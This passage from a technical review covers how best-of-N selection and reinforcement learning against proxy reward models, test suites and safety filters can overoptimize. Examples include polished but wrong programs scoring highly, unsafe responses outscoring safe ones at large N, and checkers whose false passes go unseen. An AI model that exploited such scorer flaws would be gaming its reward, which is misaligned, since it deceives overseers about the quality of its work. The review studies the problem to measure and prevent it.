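When the scorer is trained on weaker data, quality can start to fall after only a few dozen candidates. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that quality fell beyond N = 32 when the scorer had little training data. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues, in which 25% of the labels were wrong and quality fell beyond N = 16. These are early replications with older models, and the values of N at which quality began to fall don't carry over to current scorers.

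### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning against the same proxies, the gold score fitted

R = d(α − β log d)

with different values of α and β. The logarithm grows much more slowly than d itself, so the penalty builds up later. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were three times β, the peak would be at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. Best-of-N would need about 10²⁴ candidates to get that far.

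This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer. It uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, partly because each step starts from the already modified model, and some of the change in the model has nothing to do with the score. So 10 nats of each are not the same amount of optimization. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak gold score.

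Penalizing KL divergence during training didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the team saw signs that this result depends on their training settings.

The reinforcement learning law also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels would raise the gold score. Suppose the team splits the training into k rounds of length d/k and trains a new proxy on new outputs before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. This gain can't keep growing with k, because the law breaks down at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite. The team derived this formula but didn't test it.

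The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well.

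### Where the downturn comes from

The half-quality, half-error model of the previous section has no turning point, but it explains the first term of the law. The highest of N Gaussian scores grows roughly as √(2·KL), or √2 times d. If quality and error are Gaussian and independent, the winner's expected quality therefore rises almost linearly with d. When quality has variance 1, the slope is about √2 times the correlation between score and quality. That correlation is 0.71 for the half-error scorer, so the slope is about 1 and the winner's true quality stays close to the benefit column above. β is therefore zero in the Gaussian model, and a fitted β above zero measures how far a real scorer departs from that model.

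Gao and colleagues also show that if quality is Gaussian, independent errors confined to a narrow range can't cause a downturn. Their real proxies did produce one, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. They think the main cause is that selection finds answers unlike those the proxy trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

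A scorer like this can produce a downturn even if its scores are Gaussian. Suppose candidates that score s standard deviations above average have an expected gold score of 0.71s − 0.125s², plus a constant. The expected gold score then rises with s up to s = 2.8, a level that only about one candidate in 430 exceeds, and falls beyond it. Since the winner's s is roughly √2 times d, its gold score is roughly d − 0.25d², which is the law in the worked example. Like scorer Y, this scorer would look fine on a validation set of ordinary answers.

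The downturn doesn't contradict the Gaussian theory, because that theory assumes errors are independent of quality, and this scorer increasingly overrates the answers it scores highest. Heavy-tailed errors would also produce a downturn, and so would errors that are largest on bad answers, as Kwa and colleagues suspected. An operator can't tell from the shape of the gold curve alone which of these caused the downturn.

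### How much training data a search needs

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose a law for it. With M training comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they argue that the largest achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

The K part is the ceiling σ√(2K) from the previous section, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The log M part is new and means that a given dataset can support only limited improvement, however many candidates the program samples.

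The proof assumes a fixed collection of possible answers, each with an independent Gaussian quality. Each answer is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. The M comparisons contain two answers each, so they involve at most 2M different answers. The data carry no information about the quality of any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. All the gain must come from answers that are both admissible and in the data, and there are at most 2pM of these on average.

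The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the highest quality among those answers, measured from the mean, or zero if they are all below the mean. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × quality) over the same answers. Each term of that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). The rest follows the proof of the KL ceiling, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

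The ceiling grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting K in proportion to log(pM). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so N must grow in proportion to M to match the two ceilings. An operator who doubles the number of candidates should then double the scorer's training data.

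The theory is much less definite about how many candidates that is. The team's construction for showing what is achievable compares every pair among √(2M) answers, and its guaranteed gain stops growing at K = log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM). The team calls the bounds tight because, for large datasets, the gains at these two points differ by a factor of only about √2. But with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the first point corresponds to N = 20 candidates and the second to about N = 16,000. If the lower figure is nearer the truth, doubling N takes four times the data. Also, p stands in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, which nobody can measure directly.

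The theory also doesn't predict a downturn. Its ideal scorer rates each answer by its average quality given the data, the same kind of correction Smith and Winkler recommended. The winner's score therefore equals its expected quality, so a higher score always means a better expected result. Past the data ceiling, extra candidates neither help nor harm. They can do harm only if the scorer falls short of this ideal, and the proof doesn't show how far short a trained network falls.

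### Testing the data law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model and trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots on LMArena, a site for comparing models. The team paired these answers into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. For the test, the same model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts, which allowed selection up to best-of-8,192, or 8.0 nats.

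They trained ten versions of the smallest proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest average gold score each version reached at any N. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation among the ten peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar for the larger proxies, and when they replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which reweights all the answers toward high scores instead of picking one.

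They also added noise to the labels, so that 33.6% disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The law still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

That is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but it barely supports the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0% without noise. With noise it explained 95.4%, slightly more than the 95.1% for the square root. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favored the square root only for the two larger proxies.

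The team added comparisons by adding prompts, and trained in batches of 600 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and gave the proxy one training step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 steps. As a result, the fitted law mixes the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that extra steps alone do little, but they ran it on much older models and only up to 8,000 comparisons.

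The experiment also differs from the proof. None of the test answers appeared in the training comparisons, and in the proof such answers offer no gain. Answers selected by the real proxies were still better than unselected ones, because the proxies had learned features that carry over to new text. The proof accounts for this only through p, so its formula isn't a hard limit on what a trained scorer can do. The gold scores weren't Gaussian either. On the four prompts the team inspected, all the distributions leaned toward low scores, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt.

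To examine overoptimization, the team plotted gold curves for four versions of the smallest proxy, trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, with clean and with noisy labels. They discuss the heights of the peaks but don't say which curves had turned down by N = 8,192. The data are thinnest at the largest N, where the average rests on one winning answer for each of the 128 prompts. If those answers' gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.09, which is enough to hide a shallow decline.

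The peak scores are biased slightly upward because the team found each one by taking the highest gold score on the test prompts, a small case of the optimizer's curse.

### What a gold model can't show

A gold model measures how far a proxy has drifted from its training labels. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The scorer may fail on outputs unlike its training data, it may fit even the training data imperfectly, and the labels may not reflect what people intended. Experiments with a gold model can measure the first two, but the third does not arise in them because the gold model's labels are the truth by definition. The paper's announcement on the same forum suggests that the third gap may be the larger part of the problem.

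If the gold model scores confident nonsense too highly, the proxy trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and selection will favor such answers. Both models' scores will then rise while real quality falls. For this reason, the published conference version of the paper describes the measured overoptimization as a lower bound. The underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size, because a more capable proxy can reproduce the gold model's errors more accurately. Using the same architecture for both, as Gao and colleagues did, may add more shared errors.

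A falling gold curve is therefore easier to interpret than a rising one. It shows that selection has found answers on which the proxy's scores conflict with those of the gold model, even though the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels and those labels contained no human mistakes. A rising curve could reflect better answers or errors that both models share.

The choice of gold model also matters. Jinnai and colleagues used three existing reward models as proxies and a fourth, Eurus, as the gold reference for their main comparisons. The average rank correlation between each proxy's scores and the gold scores was only 0.32 to 0.40. Unlike the proxies in the usual setup, these hadn't learned from the gold model's labels, so their relationship to the gold model is more like a real scorer's relationship to the truth.

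Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a recent example of how much results depend on the gold model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Reddit votes to judge which of two short stories is better. It agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs, and they used it as the gold model for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used these smaller judges to train story-writing models by online direct preference optimization, in which the story-writing model repeatedly produces two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the model more likely to produce stories like the chosen one.

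Some of the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained by the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the gap.

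This counts against Gao and colleagues' tentative finding that equal validation loss means equal robustness. The experiments aren't directly comparable, since one used best-of-N and the other changed the writer's weights, but accuracy on a fixed set of stories didn't predict which judge would hold up under optimization. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge as the gold model, the result was inconclusive. The ranking of the two kinds of judge may therefore depend partly on the choice of gold model.

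## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, researchers can measure the true quality of the selected answer with an answer key or a set of tests instead of a gold model. This avoids the errors that a proxy and a gold model may share.

### A decline on school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) is an early report of a downturn. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The team trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the scorer, on those marks to predict the probability that a new solution was correct.

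With a scorer of 6 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches eventually find wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. They plotted the decline but did not give a figure for it in their discussion. Their other experiments mostly used 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit.

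The scorer had two likely sources of error. First, its training data marked solutions as right even when they reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Second, the scorer may often have relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning. The team suspected this because a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer.

The team trained the generator for only two passes through the data, because with more training its 100 guesses per problem became too alike, and fewer problems had a right answer among them.

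### Sixteen curves and one clear failure

Gui and colleagues ran a broader test with newer models. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Four open reward models scored each answer twice, with and without the question, giving 16 combinations of benchmark, scorer and input format.

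In 13 of the 16, measured accuracy peaked before N = 256. But in 12 of those 13, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points after the peak, and the confidence interval for the drop included zero. On GSM8K, all eight peaks came between 4 and 32 candidates, so adding candidates beyond a few dozen made no measurable difference. This doesn't contradict Cobbe and colleagues, who used different models and saw accuracy fall only beyond 400 candidates.

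The exception was Tulu-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, when it scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points).

Gui and colleagues tested whether the missing questions explained the result by scoring the same answers in two more formats. One replaced every question with the words "[Question omitted]", and the other attached a question from a different problem.

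| What Tulu-3 scored | Right answer ranked above wrong one | Accuracy of top 1%, relative to average | Peak N | Drop by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |

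Only the 6.0-point drop is statistically distinguishable from zero. With the placeholder, the scorer still had no question to work from, but there was no clear decline. The answer-only format also put the answer in the user's message, where a question normally goes, while the placeholder format kept it in the assistant's reply. This formatting change, which an operator could easily make by accident, may therefore largely explain the one clear failure in mathematics.

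The answers that Tulu-3 ranked highest in the failing format were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to mark a final answer, so a bias toward long answers can't explain the failure. Another of the four reward models, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter one, did well on MATH-500 without being shown the questions. It ranked 80% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy was highest at N = 256.

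### Polished programs that don't work

Gui and colleagues also analyzed PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt. Four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote the answers. The five tasks were competition mathematics, hard science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. Pairing each of 13 reward models with each task gave 65 pairs.

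In 59 of the pairs, the four highest-scoring of the 32 answers were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved MBPP+, a benchmark of Python exercises.

| Reward model | Right program ranked above wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
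| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |

The evidence for the last two is weak because, with so many comparisons, their losses could be due to chance. For four of the six, selection never helped, so the best policy was to take the first program. Large size did not prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

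These six ranked correct programs above incorrect ones about half the time or less, unlike scorer Y from the theory section, which ranked candidates well overall and failed only in its top 1%. Across the 65 pairs, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting N would help about as well as a measurement of the top-ranked answers did. The dataset therefore contains no clear case like scorer Y, though one would be hard to detect with only 32 answers per prompt.

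The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse correctly, define the required function, and include documentation. But they were 13 percentage points less likely to contain worked examples or assertions (statements that stop a program if a condition fails). These are correlations, so they don't prove that the polish caused the high scores.

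Results also depended on which model wrote the programs. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, those Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, but among programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often than average. By N = 32, accuracy had fallen 1.1 points from its peak with Llama's programs and 17.8 points with Haiku's. An operator who switches generators therefore can't rely on a test of the scorer on the previous generator's output.

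### The algebra of false acceptances

For programs, there is an obvious alternative to a reward model, which is to run them against tests. Like the accept-or-reject scorer described earlier, a test suite doesn't rank the programs that pass, so its false acceptances put a ceiling on the success rate. To calculate the ceiling, let p be the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right candidates that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Then

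P(right, given a pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of candidates are right, and the checker accepts all of them and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and pass, and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass. A passing candidate is therefore right about half the time, whatever N is.

A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by a/f. Here that factor is 100, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into roughly even odds. For a passing candidate to be right 90% of the time, the checker could accept only about one wrong candidate in 900. Adding a second checker with the original checker's error rate would raise the chance that a candidate passing both is right to 99%, but only if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. Two sets of tests by the same author may well miss the same bugs.

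A larger N makes it more likely that at least one candidate passes. In this example, that happens in 18% of pools of 10, 87% of pools of 100 and nearly all pools of 1,000. If the program submits the first candidate that passes, it is right 9%, 44% and 50% of the time, respectively. The success rate levels off but never falls. However, the chance of submitting a wrong answer rises almost exactly as fast as the chance of submitting a right one.

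### Weak tests and weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a few tests per exercise, and other researchers had published extended versions with many more. The team used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the ground truth. They sampled at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

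The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, a model could be no more accurate than its passing programs, and for many of the weaker models this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the exercises less well and write more fragile programs, but the formula predicts part of the trend even if a weaker model's wrong programs are no more likely to pass. If a checker accepts every right program and 5% of wrong ones, passing programs are right 99% of the time when the generator is right 80% of the time, and 83% of the time when it is right 20% of the time.

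Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. In one, a function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained no decimals. Other programs failed on empty lists or ran too slowly on large inputs. Some exercises don't specify how to handle unusual inputs, so a few of these failures are debatable.

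Brown (2025), in a master's thesis at Oxford, reports more optimistic results. The share of problems with at least one correct sample often rose in proportion to the logarithm of N over four orders of magnitude. On every task in the study with automatic verification, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat a single attempt by GPT-4o when it was sampled repeatedly. These results are compatible with the less optimistic ones because sampling can keep adding correct answers, but the system benefits only if the checker can separate them from the wrong ones.

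### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Stroebl and colleagues then scored a right program as 1, no submission as 0, and a wrong program as a loss. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

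The early peak comes from mixing easy and hard exercises. Suppose the generator is right 50% of the time on half the exercises and 1% of the time on the rest. The checker accepts every right program and 1% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first program that passes, trying at most N times. With these invented numbers and a cost of 4 for a wrong program, the results are:

| N | Submits a right program | Submits a wrong program | Submits nothing | Average value |
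|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 0.7% | 73.8% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 50.4% | 2.9% | 46.7% | 0.39 |
| 20 | 57.8% | 8.7% | 33.4% | 0.23 |
| 100 | 71.3% | 22.0% | 6.7% | −0.17 |

As N grows, the share of exercises solved keeps rising, but the average value peaks at N = 5 and is negative by N = 100. The system finishes most of the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, where about half of the passing programs are wrong. The share of submitted programs that are wrong rises from 3% to 24%, even though the checker treats every program the same way.

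This is a weaker kind of downturn than the one Cobbe and colleagues observed, because it disappears if wrong answers carry no penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found that for some model families, including Code Llama, false acceptances rose only slowly with N. When the penalty was low, these models could make many more attempts before the value fell. The team couldn't explain why these families differed from the others.

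An operator who sees only passes and failures can't tell how many of the passes are false. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning against a fixed checker. The proof compares a world in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both worlds, the training records have the same distribution, so an alarm based on those records goes off equally often in each. The argument also applies to best-of-N, because the log of a search contains only the candidates and the checker's verdicts. The remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by other means. The proof allows any accepted answer to be right or wrong, so an operator who knows the subject may be able to learn more from the records.

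### Ranking the candidates that pass

The ceiling on the success rate holds when the system submits either a random passing candidate or the first one it finds. Many systems instead rank the passing candidates with a second scorer, which can raise or lower the share of false passes among the candidates they submit.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied a system that removes responses a safety filter rejects and returns the remaining response that a reward model scores highest. A separate classifier judged whether the returned response was safe. With one reward model, the share of returned responses that had passed the filter but were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a different reward model but the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

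A larger pool makes it less likely that every response the filter accepts is unsafe. At N = 256, such cases accounted for only 1.6% of returned responses with either reward model. But a larger pool also creates more chances for an unsafe response to outscore all the safe ones, which happened in 11.7% of cases with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second.

Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe responses that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of reward scores than safe ones, the system almost always returns an unsafe response at large enough N. In their simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as wide for unsafe candidates as for safe ones. The system returned an unsafe candidate about 2% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192. A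 stricter filter delays this, since the N required is roughly inversely proportional to the share of candidates that are unsafe but pass. In the experiment with real responses, a learned classifier judged safety, so the percentages from that experiment are less certain than results checked against an answer key.

### Robot actions with a known error

The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* allow a cleaner comparison, because the researchers added the scorer's errors themselves. The scorer was a physics simulator that predicted the outcome of each candidate action and weighted safety and task progress equally. They added noise of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

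The single obstacle-avoidance task described earlier was one of the worse cases. This table covers all 60 tasks, with the three kinds of error pooled:

| Candidates and scorer | Completed safely | Broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed scorers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, error-free scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The flawed scorers still helped slightly on average. They achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations.

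Some groups of tasks had worse results with more candidates. In the hardest tasks involving interaction with people, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so chance could explain the change, and the team highlighted this group because it showed a strong effect. In a task that required placing a frying pan, the average predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while their reward without the simulated error fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never succeeded at this task, but its success rate reached 100% with an error-free scorer.

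A replay of saved decisions gives better evidence of how this happens. The team discarded every action that the noisy simulator predicted would violate a safety constraint, then chose the remaining action with the best predicted progress. The chosen action still violated a constraint in 95 decisions when the team used the first 5 candidates at each decision, and in 161 when it used all 75. Some of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first 5 candidates passed the safety check, so the robot had no action to choose. But the extra candidates could also give an unsafe action more chances to be predicted to be both safe and productive. No rule that relies only on the simulator's predictions can remove these actions.

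### How common downturns are

Clear harm from selection was uncommon in the two broad comparisons. Gui and colleagues found one clear case among 16 combinations in mathematics and about four among the 65 pairs in PPE. Accuracy more often kept improving or leveled off. These rates depend on which scorers the researchers included, and several of the reward models in PPE were old by 2026. The largest pools in these comparisons contained 256 and 32 candidates, too few to show the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

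In all of the clear failures, the scorer ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. But poor ranking isn't enough to cause a downturn. Tulu-3 ranked 57% of pairs correctly on GSM8K without the questions, and its accuracy fell by just 0.2 points after the peak, well within the noise. The failures also depended on how the scorer received the answers and which model wrote them. A ranking test is therefore most useful when it uses the same input format and generator as the planned search. It can identify scorers as poor as those in these experiments, but it is unlikely to reveal errors too rare to appear in a small sample.

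## When the score is an estimated likelihood

Most of the scorers in these experiments predicted how much people would like an answer or whether it was correct. A search over theories can instead use a scorer that estimates likelihoods. A likelihood doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and its scale has a fixed meaning. If two theories start out equally probable and one has a log-likelihood 10 nats higher, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1.

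For some theories, a computer can calculate the likelihood exactly, so a search can overfit only the finite data. For others, a network has to estimate the likelihood, and selection then also favors theories whose likelihood the network overestimates.

### Theories that a computer can score

Suppose each theory is a program that reads the earlier observations and outputs a probability for every possible next one. Summing the log probabilities it assigned to the actual observations gives its log likelihood, with no scorer error. But some theories will fit these particular observations by luck, and a larger pool contains more of them.

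This kind of luck is cheap to guard against. Suppose each of n independent observations adds between 0 and 1 to a theory's score. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the average contribution exceeds its long-run value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of N theories is at most N times as large. Setting N·e^(−2nε²) equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

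ε = √((ln N + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.012 for a single theory, 0.022 for 1,000 theories and 0.029 for a million. Searching a million theories instead of 1,000 therefore raises the possible overestimate by only about 30%, and quadrupling the number of observations halves it.

Log likelihoods usually have a wider range. If every theory must assign each possible observation a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, an observation's contribution to the log likelihood can vary by up to 6.9 nats, and the bound becomes 0.15 nats per observation for 1,000 theories and 0.20 for a million. Without a floor like this, the bound doesn't apply, because a single observation with zero probability under a theory makes that theory's log likelihood negative infinity.

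The bound also requires theories that don't depend on the data used to score them. A generator given the measurements can copy them into a program, which then predicts them perfectly. An operator can prevent this by giving the generator half the data and scoring on the other half. Alternatively, the operator can set N to the number of programs the generator could have written. There are about 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so ln N is 694 and ε, for contributions between 0 and 1, is 0.19. Shorter programs have a tighter bound, which is a reason to prefer them whether or not nature is simple.

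The bound limits how much a theory's predictive record can overstate its quality, but it can't decide between theories with similar scores. Over 10,000 observations, 0.2 nats per observation adds up to 2,000 nats, far more than the 10 nats that might separate two theories. An exact posterior can decide between them because it compares the theories on the same data and divides the probability among all of them.

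### Theories with adjustable constants

Many theories leave some constants open, such as the strength of a force. The likelihood is then an average over the possible values, weighted by how plausible each was before the data. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its main advantage with the irregular orbit of Mercury. The hypothesis of an undiscovered planet could have explained many orbits, so it gave no single orbit much probability. General relativity allowed almost no orbit except the observed one, so its marginal likelihood is much higher.

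The marginal likelihood can be calculated exactly only in special cases, so it often has to be estimated even without a learned scorer. The simplest method draws random values of the constants and averages the resulting likelihoods. This is unbiased, but in a complex model random values almost never fit the data, so the estimate varies enormously from one run to the next. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the single best setting of the constants. In one of Lotfi and colleagues' examples, many settings fit equally well. As the range of allowed settings widened, the true marginal likelihood stayed roughly constant, but the log of the Laplace estimate kept falling because the approximation counted only one of the equally good settings.

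These errors can reverse a ranking. Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image-recognition networks using the Laplace estimate. Networks with higher estimates were more accurate on test images when the prior strongly favored small weights, but tended to be less accurate when the prior was weak. The choice of prior barely changed the networks' accuracy.

Even a correctly computed marginal likelihood can favor a worse predictor. One experiment used 100 points from a curve made of nine frequencies to compare a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one. The simpler model fitted the curve much worse but had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 to 28.9. The marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, and the early ones, made before the model has learned much, count as much as the later ones. The nine-frequency model predicted better after about 50 observations, but its marginal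 likelihood didn't overtake the simpler model's until 297 observations. A better prior on the nine-frequency model's constants removed the problem.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a wide search can overfit the marginal likelihood, although some Bayesian researchers have considered wider searches safe because this measure penalizes complexity. A wide enough search will include a model whose prior is concentrated on one badly overfitted solution, and this model counts as simple because it can produce hardly any other dataset. The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, each for one data point given the earlier ones. Lotfi and colleagues recommend leaving the early predictions out of the product. The resulting measure matched test performance much better, but they warn that a search can overfit it too.

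### When more data doesn't help

Suppose a network estimates the likelihood of a theory written in English. Whether more observations help depends on how the network's errors combine. If the errors are independent across observations, they partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of observations. The true gap between two theories grows in proportion to the number of observations, so it eventually exceeds the error.

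But if the network misinterprets a sentence in the theory, it will probably make the same mistake on every observation. Suppose a false theory is worse than the true one by 0.01 nats per observation, but the network overrates it by 0.02. The scorer then favors the false theory more strongly as data accumulates, by 1 nat after 100 observations and by 100 nats after 10,000.

An operator can partly measure these errors by writing some theories both in English and as programs, then comparing the network's estimates with the likelihoods computed from the programs. But theories that can be written as programs may be easier to score.

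### One true theory among a thousand

The numbers in this example are invented. A pool contains one true theory, and every other candidate is a different theory with a log posterior 10 nats lower. The network's errors are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The third column shows how often a rival gets the highest score. The last column shows the true theory's weight when the scores are converted into weights that add up to 100%, averaged over many draws of the errors.

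| N | Exact posterior of the true theory | A rival has the top score | True theory's average estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | 6% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 22% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 46% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 69% | 15% |

When the typical error is 3 nats and the true theory leads each rival by 10 nats, a given rival outscores the true theory only if its error exceeds the true theory's by more than 10 nats. This happens about 0.9% of the time, but with 999 rivals, the true theory loses nearly half of all searches. Selection by exact likelihood would not choose a rival at any N in the table, even at N = 10,000, where the rivals together hold 31% of the posterior.

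This decline occurs even with Gaussian errors, under which larger searches kept improving in the half-quality, half-error model. In that model new candidates could be better than the old ones, but here the pool already contains the true theory, so extra candidates can only add wrong theories that might outscore it. The calculation therefore applies to a search that continues after it has found the right theory, and an operator cannot tell from the scores that this has happened.

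With ten times as much data, the gap is 100 nats. If the network repeats its mistakes on every observation, the standard deviation of its errors grows to 30 nats, and rivals win exactly as often as before. If its mistakes are independent across observations, the standard deviation grows only to 9.5 nats, and rivals almost never win.

### Averaging with estimated weights

The averages proposed for Scientist AI would not rely only on the top theory, but they need accurate weights too, as the last column of the table shows. At N = 1,000, the true theory should have 96% of the weight but gets 37% on average.

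Unbiased errors in the scores make the weights much too large on average, because weights are exponentials of scores. An error of +3 nats multiplies a theory's weight by about 20, and an error of −3 nats divides it by the same factor, so the average of the two is well above the correct weight. Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ multiply the weight by e^(σ²/2) on average, which is about 90 when σ = 3, although the median factor is still 1.

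The true theory gets one draw from this distribution, and half the time its weight is too low. Each of the 999 rivals also gets one draw, and some of those draws are the rare huge ones. The rivals' combined weight should be 0.045 times the true theory's correct weight, but it averages 4.1 times that weight.

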